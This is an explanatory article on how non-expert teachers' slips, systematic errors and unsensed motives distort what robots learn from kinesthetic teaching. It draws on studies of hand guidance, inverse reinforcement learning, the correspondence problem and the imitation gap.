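# How Untrained Teachers' Mistakes Shape What Robots Learn from Physical Guidance

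## What does a robot learn when a person guides its arm?

In kinesthetic teaching, a person takes hold of a robot's arm and moves it through a task while the robot records its own joint positions. The method is a form of learning from demonstration, the branch of robotics that builds behaviour from examples instead of instructions. It is attractive because the teacher does not need to know how to program. However, the robot has little besides the recording to learn from, and the recording includes whatever the teacher did by accident as well as what they intended.

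Suppose someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table. They grip the arm near the wrist and draw it downwards. Halfway there, the wrist rolls further than they intended and the cup tips by perhaps thirty degrees. They level it a second later and set it down. The person would call this a decent demonstration with one mistake in it, but the robot has a list of numbers with nothing to mark the tilt as a mistake.

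### Moving the arm and recording the motion

A person can move the arm by hand because the robot supports the arm's weight, which is called gravity compensation. The controller uses a model of the mass of the arm and whatever the gripper carries to compute the motor torque each joint needs to hold the arm up. In *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the controller supplies this torque with "zero position stiffness", so no spring-like force pulls the arm back towards a planned pose. The PR2, the two-armed research robot used in *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (Sakr, Li and colleagues, 2022), gets a similar effect from mechanical springs.

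A weightless arm still takes effort to move because the person has to start and steer it against its inertia, as Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*. Collecting demonstrations can take hours, and tired people give worse ones. If the arm has spare joints, its elbow can also swing while the hand stays still, so the teacher has to manage both. Either problem could cause the teacher to tip a cup during a demonstration.

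When a person guides a robot's arm, the robot mainly records its joint angles, which are measured by sensors in the joints. It computes the position and tilt of its hand from those angles and the geometry of the arm. Because the recorded motion is the robot's own, nobody has to translate a human arm's motion into a robot's. This removes at least part of the correspondence problem, which is the difficulty of mapping a teacher's body and senses onto a robot with different ones.

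Forces are harder to measure. An arm with torque sensors can estimate the person's push by comparing the measured torque with the torque its model predicts, but an error in the gravity model then shows up as a push that nobody made. Tuma and colleagues had to filter out such phantom forces. Many systems also save camera images, but the guiding hand tends to block the view of the spot where the gripper meets the object. Kim and colleagues note that earlier systems dealt with this by repeating each motion without the person or by editing the images afterwards.

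All of this describes a demonstration, in which a person guides the robot through one complete task while its motion is recorded. A physical correction is a push or pull on a robot that is already carrying out a task, meant to change how the robot does it. The arm typically behaves like a spring and damper around its planned path, so it gives way under the hand and pulls back. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who presses the arm down to bring a cup nearer the table and accidentally tilts the cup. The robot compares its planned motion with the motion the push suggests, and an update rule turns the difference into a change in the robot's objective. A one-second slip may make up most of a correction, though it would be only a small part of a twenty-second demonstration.

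### Replay, copy or infer

The simplest thing a robot can do with a demonstration is replay the recorded motion, so the cup tips by thirty degrees at the same point every time. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested replay with eight participants, who taught a robot three tasks on a board of small electronic parts. Replays of the hand-guided demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time for picking up a peg, 83% for touching a point with a probe and 58% for wrapping a cable. Across hand guidance and the study's two remote-control methods, most failures came from handling errors, such as a poor grasp or a missing final step, rather than from misunderstanding the goal. Replay limits the effect of a slip in the recording, because the robot repeats it only at the point where it occurred.

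Behaviour cloning trains a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, to match the person's actions across all the recorded situations. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes this as minimising the divergence between the human's policy and the robot's. Divergence measures only how closely the two policies agree, so a bad action counts as much as a good one.

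How the robot handles the cup depends on the kind of policy it learns. Suppose the person holds the cup level in nine demonstrations and tips it by thirty degrees in one. A policy that outputs the average action will tip the cup by about three degrees at that point, which probably spills nothing. A policy that can represent several alternatives will hold the cup level most of the time and tip it by the full thirty degrees in roughly one run out of ten. Copying can work well when the demonstrations are good. A policy trained by Kim and colleagues picked up and placed a cube in 90% of attempts, though the teacher guided only the arm by hand and controlled the robot's fingers through a webcam.

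Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reason for the motion. The robot assumes that the person was pursuing some objective, a function that scores how good a motion is, and searches for the objective that would explain what it recorded. The robot's designers usually supply a list of features, measured aspects of a motion such as the cup's height above the table, its distance from a laptop or how upright it is. Each feature has a weight, written θ, that says how much it counts. Adding up each feature along the whole motion ξ gives a set of totals, Φ(ξ), and the score of the motion is

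R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ),

in other words each total times its weight, summed. Losey and colleagues use this form, and so do Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, whose robot also carries a cup across a cluttered table.

The slip lowers the total for uprightness. If the person could have kept the cup level and did not, the robot can only infer that uprightness matters less than a level demonstration would have implied. It therefore stores a lower weight on uprightness everywhere, rather than a tilt at a particular place. When somebody moves the table, the robot plans a new motion and may tilt the cup where the person never did, because tilting there shortens the path. The mistake carries over to the new motion because a learned objective generalises, which is also the method's main advantage. Losey and colleagues prefer learning an objective to adjusting a path for this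 reason, since a person who corrects the robot towards one table gets a robot that also moves closer to the next.

### The assumption about the teacher

Nobody guides an arm perfectly, and most versions of inverse reinforcement learning allow for that with the Boltzmann model, the assumption that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′)),

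where the sum runs over all the motions ξ′ that the person could have made. The confidence parameter β says how closely the person's actions are expected to fit the objective. At β = 0 every motion is equally likely and the demonstration carries no information. As β grows, the model comes to expect the best motion nearly every time. The usual practice, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to fix β in advance as a single number for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

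Suppose there are only two possible motions, identical except that one keeps the cup level and has an uprightness total of 1, while the other tilts it and has a total of 0. If the person keeps the cup level in nine demonstrations out of ten, those demonstrations are most likely when β times the uprightness weight equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. With ninety-nine out of a hundred, the product would be 4.6. If the person gives only one demonstration and tilts the cup, the best fit is minus infinity. The robot would then infer that the person wants the coffee spilled, unless its designers have limited the weights beforehand.

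Only the product of β and θ appears in the formula, so a wrong guess at β rescales every weight by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about teachers who are more or less random than the learner assumes. The error is harmless if the robot then plans the single highest-scoring motion, because doubling every weight does not change which motion scores highest. A problem arises when the person is more careful about some features than others. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and show that if the person paid no attention to the laptop, every possible weight on distance to the laptop explains the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore cannot tell from the recording alone whether the person did not care about the laptop or cared but was busy keeping the cup upright.

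These methods all assume that what the teacher does is close to the best way of getting what the teacher wants. Sakr and colleagues observe that most techniques for learning from demonstration assume optimal demonstrations. The Boltzmann model makes a weaker assumption, but still a strong one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the reward of each option perfectly. Such a person knows exactly how bad each tilt is and errs only in choosing. Someone who has never held a robot arm can also misjudge the options themselves, for example by not knowing that the wrist is about to reach the end of its travel.

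How much a wrong model of the teacher matters is not fully settled. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred objective. In its experiments, however, the error shrank steadily as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour, across several kinds of bias and several environments. A rough model of human error therefore still seems worth having.

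### Three sources of distortion

Random errors, such as a slip, a tremor or a moment's distraction, differ from one attempt to the next. More demonstrations help, though not equally for every method. If the cup leans left in one demonstration and right in another, a policy that averages the wrist angles will hold it nearly level. Errors in a feature such as uprightness don't average out, because a lean to either side lowers it. The Boltzmann model can allow for this loss if β is about right, but a learner that assumes a perfect teacher cannot. In simulations reported in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), learners that assumed an optimal demonstrator did poorly if the demonstrator was at all noisy.

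Systematic error goes in the same direction every time. For example, a person may find it awkward to hold the wrist level close to the body, and so tip the cup in six demonstrations out of ten. In the two-motion case, the fitted value is then about −0.4, a mild preference for tilting. A hundred demonstrations at the same rate give the same value with more certainty. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes more generally that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, no number of demonstrations removes the bias. Consistent demonstrations are therefore not necessarily good ones. Sakr and colleagues warn that people may keep repeating the same errors because they do not understand what the robot learns or how. Real teachers presumably make both random and systematic errors. One of the simulated teachers that Losey and colleagues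 built does too, with pushes that scatter at random around a point slightly too close to the teacher's own body.

The remaining source is information that the teacher has but the recording lacks, and in this case the teacher may have made no mistake. The person can see that the cup is empty, so they tip it freely to get past a shelf. The recorded joint angles would be the same if the cup were full. Unless a camera or some other sensor detects whether the cup holds coffee, the robot cannot connect the tilt to the cup being empty, and it will either copy the tilt with a full cup or learn that keeping the cup upright matters little.

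### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert teacher here means a person without training in robotics or robot learning, but studies define the term very differently. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the non-experts were twelve people from a university campus working with a simulated arm, and the experts were the authors. *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017) refers to "non-expert but technically savvy" users, and its five participants were students with experience in robotics, engineering and computer science. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) defines a non-expert as anyone who has never programmed a robot, and 65% of its participants studied engineering or computer science.

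Studies of physical guidance also tend to recruit people with technical backgrounds or some experience with robots. In the two experiments by Losey and colleagues, 21 of the 22 participants had technical backgrounds, although none had used that robot before. Merker and colleagues' twelve participants rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average. Five of the eight in the replay study by Vanc and colleagues had never taught a robot by hand. *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019) included three people who had never dealt with any robot, but they too came from a computer science and engineering community. The sixteen participants in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) were closer to the definition of an untrained teacher, and nine of them had never interacted with a robot. So were some of Sakr and colleagues' 27 participants, whose experience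 ranged from none to six years or more.

Engineers may well make fewer mistakes than other people, in which case these samples understate the problem. But Sakr and colleagues caution that stated expertise is not enough to judge the quality of someone's demonstrations. They measure quality by how well the robot performs the task afterwards.

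## What mistakes do untrained people make when they guide a robot?

In 1995 Kaiser and colleagues divided the flaws in human demonstrations into unnecessary, incorrect and unmotivated actions, and researchers such as Sakr and colleagues still cite the division. Suppose again that someone is guiding a robot's arm towards a table with a cup of coffee in its gripper. Swinging the cup out to the side to get a better hold on the wrist and then bringing it back is unnecessary, because it adds nothing to the task. Setting the cup down half over the edge of the table is incorrect. An unmotivated action, despite its name, has a reason, but one the robot cannot sense. If the person steers around the steam from a kettle, for example, the recording will contain a detour through what looks like empty space.

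These classes are easier to define than to apply. Kaiser and colleagues themselves found it difficult to tell incorrect actions from correct ones. *Consistency Matters* (Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2024) uses path length to measure unnecessary motion, because someone who struggles with the arm takes a longer route than someone who moves it directly. But the detour around the steam also lengthens the path, and a robot cannot distinguish a sensible detour from a clumsy one without knowing why the person moved that way.

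### Trouble with the arm itself

Untrained users struggle to produce smooth demonstrations without collisions. *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots* (Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang, 2023) attributes this in part to the physical work of moving the arm and to users' unfamiliarity with it. A robot arm does not move like a human arm, and people who have never handled a robot arm don't know what it can do.

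Fischer, Kirstein and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Types of Robot Control for Programming by Demonstration*, identified three common errors. Users pressed too hard on the gripper's fingers, moved the arm into a singularity, or drove one part of the robot into another (a self-collision). It is tempting to hold the robot by its fingers because they are closest to the work, but too much pressure can damage them.

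A singularity is a posture in which the arm cannot move its hand in some direction, however its joints turn. A person's arm has one at full stretch, where the hand can still swing up, down or sideways but cannot go any further out. In general the velocity of the robot's hand, ẋ, depends on the velocities of its joints, q̇, through

ẋ = J(q) q̇,

where J(q) is a matrix called the Jacobian, which changes with the joint angles q. Roboticists measure how freely the hand can move by the manipulability, √det(J Jᵀ), which falls to zero at a singularity.

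Difficulties begin before the arm is fully stretched. Suppose an arm with two 40-centimetre links, moving in a plane, has to bring its hand straight back towards the shoulder at 10 centimetres a second. The elbow has to turn at about 20 degrees a second if it is bent by 90 degrees, but at about 164 degrees a second if it is bent by only 10. At full stretch, no finite elbow speed would move the hand back at that rate.

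The person guiding the arm may notice only that it has become awkward to push. If the robot later replays the recorded joint angles, it passes through the same posture again, possibly without trouble. However, many methods learn the path of the robot's hand and calculate the joint angles afterwards, which can require joint speeds that the motors cannot reach. In their 2022 study, Sakr and colleagues used a damped version of this calculation to avoid the problem. Tuma and colleagues built a controller that helps people move the arm, but its estimate of the person's push becomes unreliable near a singularity, so the help fades out there and leaves only gravity compensation. Fischer and colleagues did not study how any of the three errors they described affected what a robot learned.

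Joints can also move only so far, and a person who is watching the gripper can easily push one to its limit. Vanc and colleagues point out that hand guidance requires attention to the whole arm. In their experiments, a participant could finish one movement with the arm badly positioned for the next, especially in tasks that involved wrapping a cable.

Some teachers instead move the arm too little. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, in *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions*, asked 28 university students to guide a humanoid robot's arm through cleaning tasks, with no experimenter in the room. In the first session, the students cleaned 78.5% of the target area on average. On the first task, they moved one of the elbow joints through about 41 degrees, compared with 66 degrees two sessions later. The four least successful students rarely used both hands and barely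 touched the robot's upper arm. The robot had asked everyone not to stretch its arm too far, which may have made some of them overcautious. The robot only pretended to learn, so the results describe how people guided it, not what a learning method would have learned from their guidance.

In the same study, some students made a mistake peculiar to physical contact: they pushed the robot out of position. The researchers discarded the success scores for 12 of 560 demonstrations because the student had noticeably moved the robot or it stood in the wrong place. Joint angles alone would not reveal either problem, because if the base shifts by five centimetres, the same angles put the hand five centimetres from where it was before.

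### Mistakes with objects

Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, counted mistakes in a longer task, moving a milk or yogurt carton from a box to a supermarket shelf. The robot can only grasp the carton from the top while it is in the box, but it cannot put it on the shelf that way. The teacher therefore has to put the carton down on a table and grasp it again from the side. Sixteen people guided the arm through this after fifteen minutes of familiarisation. When they demonstrated the whole task in one go, they made these mistakes among others:

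| Mistake | Occurrences per 100 trials | Expected effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Touching other objects on the way | 18.6 | Pushes those objects |
| Moving the carton by hand or letting it fall | 16.3 | Reaches for a carton that is somewhere else |
| Passing close to other objects | 14.0 | Touches them on a later run |
| Moving the arm while the gripper opens or closes | 7.0 | Grasps unreliably |
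| Moving back and forth | 4.7 | Moves jerkily |

The counts are small. The percentages fit a total of 43 trials, which would make the last row two occurrences. The effects are predictions from an analysis of what could go wrong in the task, not measurements.

Nudging the carton into a better position by hand would be quite reasonable when teaching a human apprentice, because it makes the task easier for everyone present. But the robot's policy in this study had no camera input and relied on the carton being where the recording implied.

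Ajanović and colleagues found at least one error in 76% of trials when participants taught the task in one go, and in about 55% when they taught it in segments. These figures appear to include gripper malfunctions, which are not the teacher's fault, so the share of trials with a teaching mistake is probably lower. The researchers also watched for planning mistakes, such as skipping the second grasp and trying to put the carton straight onto the shelf, or putting it down at the edge of the robot's reach and being unable to continue.

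For physical corrections, the robot carried out the task after the first demonstration, and the participant could take hold of it wherever it strayed. The system needed only a brief push back to a part of the motion it had already learned, but participants tended to keep guiding the arm until the end of the task. They found it hard to judge when to start and stop, and five of them mentioned this in their comments. Because the robot added whatever they did to its data, a correction that went on too long also changed motion that had been fine.

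### Hand guidance compared with remote control

Many of these mistakes could also happen with a joystick. To compare the methods, Vanc and colleagues had eight people aged 24 to 40 teach a robot the same three tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures tracked by a sensor. The tasks were to pick up a peg and drop it into a bowl, to touch a measurement point with a probe and then put the probe in the bowl, and to wrap at least two full loops of cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three variants, seven in all, so the study produced 168 demonstrations.

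The robot replayed nearly every demonstration at least three times, for more than 600 replays in total. Roughly 4% of demonstrations could have damaged the robot or the task board, so the researchers ran those only once and counted them as failures. The table shows the share of successful replays, with the average demonstration length in brackets.

| Method | Peg picking | Probe measurement | Cable wrapping |
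|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 88.0% (17.4 s) | 83.0% (19.5 s) | 58.1% (24.0 s) |
| Joystick | 99.2% (26.1 s) | 80.3% (39.2 s) | 53.1% (65.3 s) |
| Hand gestures | 92.7% (38.2 s) | 72.2% (41.6 s) | 48.8% (74.8 s) |

The joystick did best on the peg task, which mostly required a straight approach from above. Hand guidance led on the other two tasks, where the participant had to turn the gripper precisely or maintain contact with the board, but its lead over the joystick is too small to mean much. There were only 16 hand-guided demonstrations of cable wrapping, so one recording that failed on every replay would lower the success rate by about six points, which is more than the five-point gap. On the probe task, one such recording out of 24 would lower the rate by about four points, and the gap is under three.

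The difference in time is much clearer. Wrapping the cable took 24 seconds with hand guidance and 65 with the joystick, and the joystick times varied far more from person to person. Participants also found hand guidance less mentally demanding, rating it 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. They found it less frustrating too, at 2.14, against 3.57 for the joystick and 3.00 for gestures. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.57.

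With all three methods, most failed replays came from poor execution rather than a misunderstood goal, though Vanc and colleagues don't give a count for each type of failure.

The study does not show that untrained teachers understand what a robot needs from them. Before teaching each task, the participants heard an explanation of it and did it with one of their own hands. They also had practical advice, such as keeping the cable in continuous contact with the fixture. The study tested whether people could record a motion that worked a second time, but it did not test learning. Because the robot only replayed recordings under the conditions in which people had made them, a teacher with a wrong idea of how robots generalise had little opportunity to show it.

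The more successful participants seemed to plan the whole task before they touched the robot. They moved smoothly and made few unnecessary adjustments. Demonstrations with a lot of hesitation, repeated turning of the gripper or a missing last step were less likely to replay successfully. Participants repeated a demonstration in only about 3% of cases. When they did, the second attempt was usually more direct.

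### Hesitation, fatigue and physical ability

The most detailed count of hesitation comes from teleoperation. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 40 passers-by in a university building use a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. Each person had up to three minutes to practise and one attempt. Robotics experts then labelled the stretches in which a person was exploring the controls, making a mistake, or moving the gripper back and forth to line it up with its target, and a script marked every pause of a second or more. These stretches and pauses made up about 48% of the recorded time, even though 33 of the 40 people completed the task.

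The figure is probably lower for hand guidance. For 75% of the time the robot was moving, participants were using a single button or stick, which moved or turned the gripper along one axis at a time. Someone holding the arm can move and turn it at once, and the short hand-guided demonstrations in Vanc and colleagues' study suggest that people do so. Ajanović and colleagues also saw very little back-and-forth movement. Still, a person who is unsure where to grasp a jar will presumably pause first with any interface.

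Physically guiding a robot tires people. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) warns that the physical demands can make hand guidance unsuitable for larger or heavier robots. Tuma and colleagues and Ajanović and colleagues both write that fatigue makes demonstrations worse and less consistent. This is plausible, but neither group measures the decline. Tuma and colleagues take the claim from earlier work, and Ajanović and colleagues give it as a reason for their study. In the cleaning study by Aliasghari and colleagues, success rose from the first task to the last within a session. The later tasks were generally easier, which complicates the comparison, but practice may well matter more than tiredness over short sessions.

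There is even less evidence on age and physical ability. Participants were aged 18 to 31 in the cleaning study, 22 to 40 in the supermarket study and 24 to 40 in the joystick comparison. Ajaykumar, Pineda and Huang note in *Older Adults' Expectations, Experiences, and Preferences in Programming Physical Robot Assistance* that little is known about whether older adults can program robots that would assist them.

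Aliasghari and colleagues found that men gave more successful demonstrations than women on average. Their background questionnaire covered age, gender and handedness but not strength or reach, so it cannot show whether physique explains the difference. A person with a tremor or a weak grip might make quite different mistakes from a 22-year-old student, and none of these studies could have detected that.

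### Random mistakes and repeated ones

The harm a mistake does over many demonstrations depends partly on whether it varies between them. Fang and colleagues argue that the flaws in non-expert demonstrations follow patterns, whereas robotics researchers often simulate them as random noise. Part of their evidence is that 52% of exploration and 59% of mistakes occurred within four seconds of a change between phases of the task. But if that includes four seconds on either side of each change, chance alone would give similar figures. The task had seven phases and lasted 84 seconds on average, so these windows would cover up to 57% of a demonstration.

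They have better evidence on where the back-and-forth alignment movements happened. Of these movements, 73% began and ended within ten centimetres of a jar or the ice cream cup. This is partly because the experts labelled a movement as alignment only if it brought the robot closer to its target. The result still fits what Vanc and colleagues saw when participants had to place the probe precisely.

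A mistake that tends to happen in a particular place can still be random in direction. People miss a measurement point when they are close to it, but one attempt may land to the left and the next to the right, so the average of many attempts could be accurate. Tremor, noise from the contact between the person's hand and the robot's arm, accidental knocks and most slipped grasps are probably also random in direction. None of the studies measured the direction of each mistake, so this classification is partly inference.

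Other mistakes naturally go in one direction. People forget the final placement, but nobody accidentally adds an extra one. Someone who is afraid of stretching the robot's arm will stop short of the far edge of the table each time, and someone who is slow to let go after a correction will always correct for too long. A person who habitually starts with the wrist turned the same way is also likely to keep hitting the same joint limit.

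Even random mistakes can shift a feature in one direction. Tilting the cup either way makes it less upright, and a wobble to either side makes the path longer. A robot that treats path length as a feature may therefore infer that the teacher doesn't much mind a long route.

### How easy it feels and how well it records intent

All eight participants in the comparison by Vanc and colleagues named hand guidance the easiest method, and five would choose it in future. They rated their satisfaction with the quality of their own teaching at 5.86 out of 7. Yet 42% of the hand-guided cable replays failed, and on the peg task hand guidance had the lowest success rate of the three methods. Ajanović and colleagues similarly found that people's preferences among teaching methods did not match how well the robot then performed.

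People can sometimes judge their own teaching well. In the cleaning study, participants who had cleaned more of the surface also rated their performance more highly, but they could see how much dirt was left. A teacher can't see in the same way that a joint is close to its limit, or that the sensors missed the reason for a movement. Hand guidance gets good ratings for ease, but these mostly reflect how much effort it takes to move the arm where the teacher wants it. A successful replay shows that the recorded motion works again in the same setting. The robot would replay the detour around the kettle perfectly, and would keep making it after the kettle was gone.

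## Does moving the robot's own body remove the mismatch between teacher and robot?

A robot that repeats the detour around the kettle has an exact record of the teacher's motion but not of the reason for it. Recording a task on the robot's own body removes the mismatch between teacher and robot only for joint positions, though roboticists often argue that it removes the mismatch altogether. The mismatch remains in what the teacher sees and feels, the forces the teacher applies, the posture of the rest of the arm, and speed.

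### The correspondence problem

When someone copies a person standing opposite who raises their left arm, the copier can raise the left arm too or, as in a mirror, the right. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn use this example in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* to show that copying always depends on some way of matching one body to another. The correspondence problem is the problem of finding that match. In their formulation, one agent passes through a series of subgoals, possibly while responding to what it senses. The imitator starts from a corresponding point and has to find actions its own body can perform that take it through corresponding subgoals as it responds to corresponding events. When a trainer raises her legs out of the water, for example, a dolphin can match her by raising its tail.

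Their formal version uses a set Φ of matching states and a set Ψ of matching action sequences. For every pair of states (x, y) in Φ and every pair of sequences (s, t) in Ψ, it requires that

(x·s, y·t) ∈ Φ,

where x·s is the state the first agent reaches by performing s from x. In other words, matching actions that start from matching states must end in matching states. A state includes the surroundings as well as the body, and sensing an event counts as a kind of action. Two agents can therefore have identical joint angles and still not correspond.

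Many correspondences can meet this condition, and which ones are good depends on how an observer measures error. Any route that gets the coffee to the table will satisfy an observer who cares only about the result, but not one who compares movements.

*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) splits the problem into two mappings. The record mapping runs from what the teacher did and sensed to what ends up in the data. The embodiment mapping runs from the data to what the robot would sense and do. A video of someone picking up a cup causes problems for both, because the camera misses how hard the fingers press and a two-fingered gripper cannot copy a five-fingered grasp. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) calls the mismatch particularly acute for video, because people and robots look and move so differently.

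When a teacher guides the arm by hand, the recorded joint angles are already the robot's own, so their embodiment mapping is trivial. Sakr and colleagues write that recording on the robot's own sensors "eliminates the correspondence problem", and *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (2022) also treats kinesthetic teaching as free of it. Calinon (2019) says more cautiously that kinesthetic teaching "simplifies" the problem. Calinon's wording seems better, because Sakr and colleagues themselves trace the mismatch to differences in sensing as well as in body structure and mechanics, and guiding the arm does not let the robot see what the teacher sees.

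### The teacher does the translating

Guiding the robot's arm through a task has the advantage that the recorded motion is both plausible and feasible for the robot. Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, call a demonstration plausible if it uses a strategy the robot could use, and feasible if the robot can actually carry it out. Turning a block over between the fingertips is implausible for a simple gripper. Twisting the wrist is plausible, but infeasible if the arm would hit its own base. Even with guidance, a new motion that the robot generates from several feasible demonstrations may not be feasible.

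The drawback is that the teacher has to work out how to do the job with the robot's arm. Praveena and colleagues asked 24 people aged 21 to 27 to stack foam and Lego blocks with a bare hand, with tongs that contained sensors, by guiding a robot arm, and by remote control. The researchers call the participants novices, though the participants rated their own familiarity with robots at 3.2 out of 7 on average. The guided demonstrations were slower, longer, jerkier and less accurate than those with the hand or the tongs. When a foam block started upside down, people using a bare hand mostly turned it over in their fingers, while people using the tongs twisted their arms, as the robot would have to.

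Physical guidance therefore moves the translation from the robot's software to the teacher, who has to do it on the spot. The robot records how well this person can operate a robot arm, which is only indirect evidence of how they would do the job themselves. Praveena and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people's assembly strategies are distorted when researchers extract them from guided demonstrations.

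Their result comes from one model of arm, and they note that some arms are easier to move than others. The participants also got faster at guiding over eight practice trials. The difference would presumably shrink with more practice or a lighter arm.

### The imitation gap

When the teacher acts on information that the robot's sensors do not provide, the robot cannot copy the teacher's behaviour fully, however many demonstrations it has. This is the imitation gap. Let s be the situation as the teacher perceives it and o the readings the robot gets. The teacher chooses action a with probability π_T(a | s). A robot that copies as well as its readings allow will learn

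π(a | o) = Σ P(s | o) π_T(a | s),

where the sum runs over all situations s, and P(s | o) says how often s lay behind the reading o in the demonstrations. The robot mixes together everything the teacher did in situations that it cannot tell apart.

Suppose the kettle was boiling in half the demonstrations, and in those the person swung the cup 20 centimetres to the side. Without a camera, the robot gets the same readings whether or not the kettle is boiling. A policy that reproduces the mix of demonstrations will make the detour in half its runs, regardless of the kettle. A policy that outputs the average will swing 10 centimetres to the side every time, which may take the cup through the steam. The detour is an example of what Kaiser and colleagues call "unmotivated actions", which are cases of the imitation gap.

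The gap can also be milder, when the teacher is consistent about something the policy has difficulty picking out. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues studied this in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), using teleoperation in a simulator instead of physical guidance. Their 18 novices had never operated a robot routinely and reported no skill at it. They had to put a mug in a box using a five-fingered robot hand, which they controlled by moving their own hand in front of a sensor.

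The novices watched the robot on a screen, so the researchers could change how it looked. Six people saw the hand's real shape. Another six saw only eleven coloured markers at the fingertips and finger joints, which let them see past the hand to the mug. The last six saw the same markers, but only the five on the thumb and index finger were coloured and the rest were grey. Each person made 100 attempts.

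The researchers then trained policies on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each group. One kind of policy received a point cloud (three-dimensional points from a depth camera) and the robot's joint readings. The other received the positions of the eleven hand markers and two points on the mug. The last two columns of the table show how often each policy put the mug in the box within 20 seconds.

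| Hand as the novices saw it | Successful demonstrations out of 600 | Policy with point cloud | Policy with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shape | 320 | 48% | 56% |
| All markers coloured | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger coloured | 441 | 46% | 57% |

The group with the coloured thumb and index finger collected the most successful demonstrations, but each group had six people, so this could be chance. Individual success rates had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points among those who saw the real shape and 17 among those who saw the coloured thumb and index finger. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups statistically.

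The demonstrations from the thumb-and-finger group produced the weakest policy when it received the point cloud and the strongest when it received the markers. The improvement, from 46.3% to 57.3%, appeared in all five training repetitions. Perhaps the novices had relied on the thumb and finger to steer, and only the marker policy received those cues in a form it could use.

There are three reasons to doubt this explanation. The novices who saw all the markers in colour saw the same markers that the marker policy received, yet switching to that policy did not improve the results from their demonstrations. The point-cloud policy also received the joint readings, from which every marker's position can be calculated, so strictly speaking it lacked no information about the hand. And the researchers used the mug's position in the simulator to narrow the marker policy's search for it. The experiment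 does show that the same demonstrations can be the best or the worst of three sets depending on what the policy receives, but it is weaker evidence about why.

Some teleoperation systems narrow the gap between what the teacher and the policy perceive by showing the operator the policy's own camera images. Limiting what the teacher sees is harder in physical guidance. A person standing next to the arm sees the whole room, hears what happens in it and feels some of the contact through the metal, while the policy may have only joint angles or the view from a wrist camera. The gap is therefore probably wider with physical guidance, although an experiment with teleoperation cannot confirm this.

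### The teacher's hand in the data

The person who guides an arm also does some of the work that the robot will later have to do alone. Suppose the task is to wipe the table, and the person presses the robot's sponge down with a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The motors support only the weight of the arm, so the person supplies all of the 10 newtons. If a spring-like controller then replays the recorded positions, it pushes with a force of

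F = K(x_target − x),

where K is the stiffness of the spring and x is the position of the robot's hand. The recorded positions are at the height of the table, so the hand reaches its target and the force falls to zero. The sponge passes over the table without wiping it. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the target would have to be 2 centimetres below the surface to restore the original force.

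Torque sensors in the joints may not reveal the problem. While the person presses down steadily, the table pushes back, and the two forces nearly cancel at the joints. The sensors register little more than the weight of the arm, however hard the person presses. A force sensor between the person's grip and the sponge would measure the contact. Praveena and colleagues built such sensors into their tongs and note that the fingers of a robot gripper could also hold them. Their participants opened and closed the robot's gripper with a button, so a guided demonstration could not include how firmly a person would have held the block.

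Forces are even harder to interpret during a physical correction, because a push may be deliberate or accidental. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*, Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2022) had people correct a fast-moving robot with a gamepad, partly for this reason and partly because touching the robot would have been unsafe.

Camera images have a related problem, because the teacher's hand is on the robot's arm in every image of a guided demonstration but absent when the policy runs. If the teacher's forearm always leans the way the arm is about to move, a policy may learn to follow the forearm and then lack that cue when it works alone. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention methods that redraw the robot in recorded images to match what the policy will later receive. Redrawing could remove the teacher's hand from the images, but the recorded motion would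 still include the effect of the teacher's push. Some earlier systems replayed the motion without the person, which gives clean images and also records the torques the motors need. This works only if the robot can complete the task during the replay, and in the wiping example it would fail to wipe.

### The elbow nobody was watching

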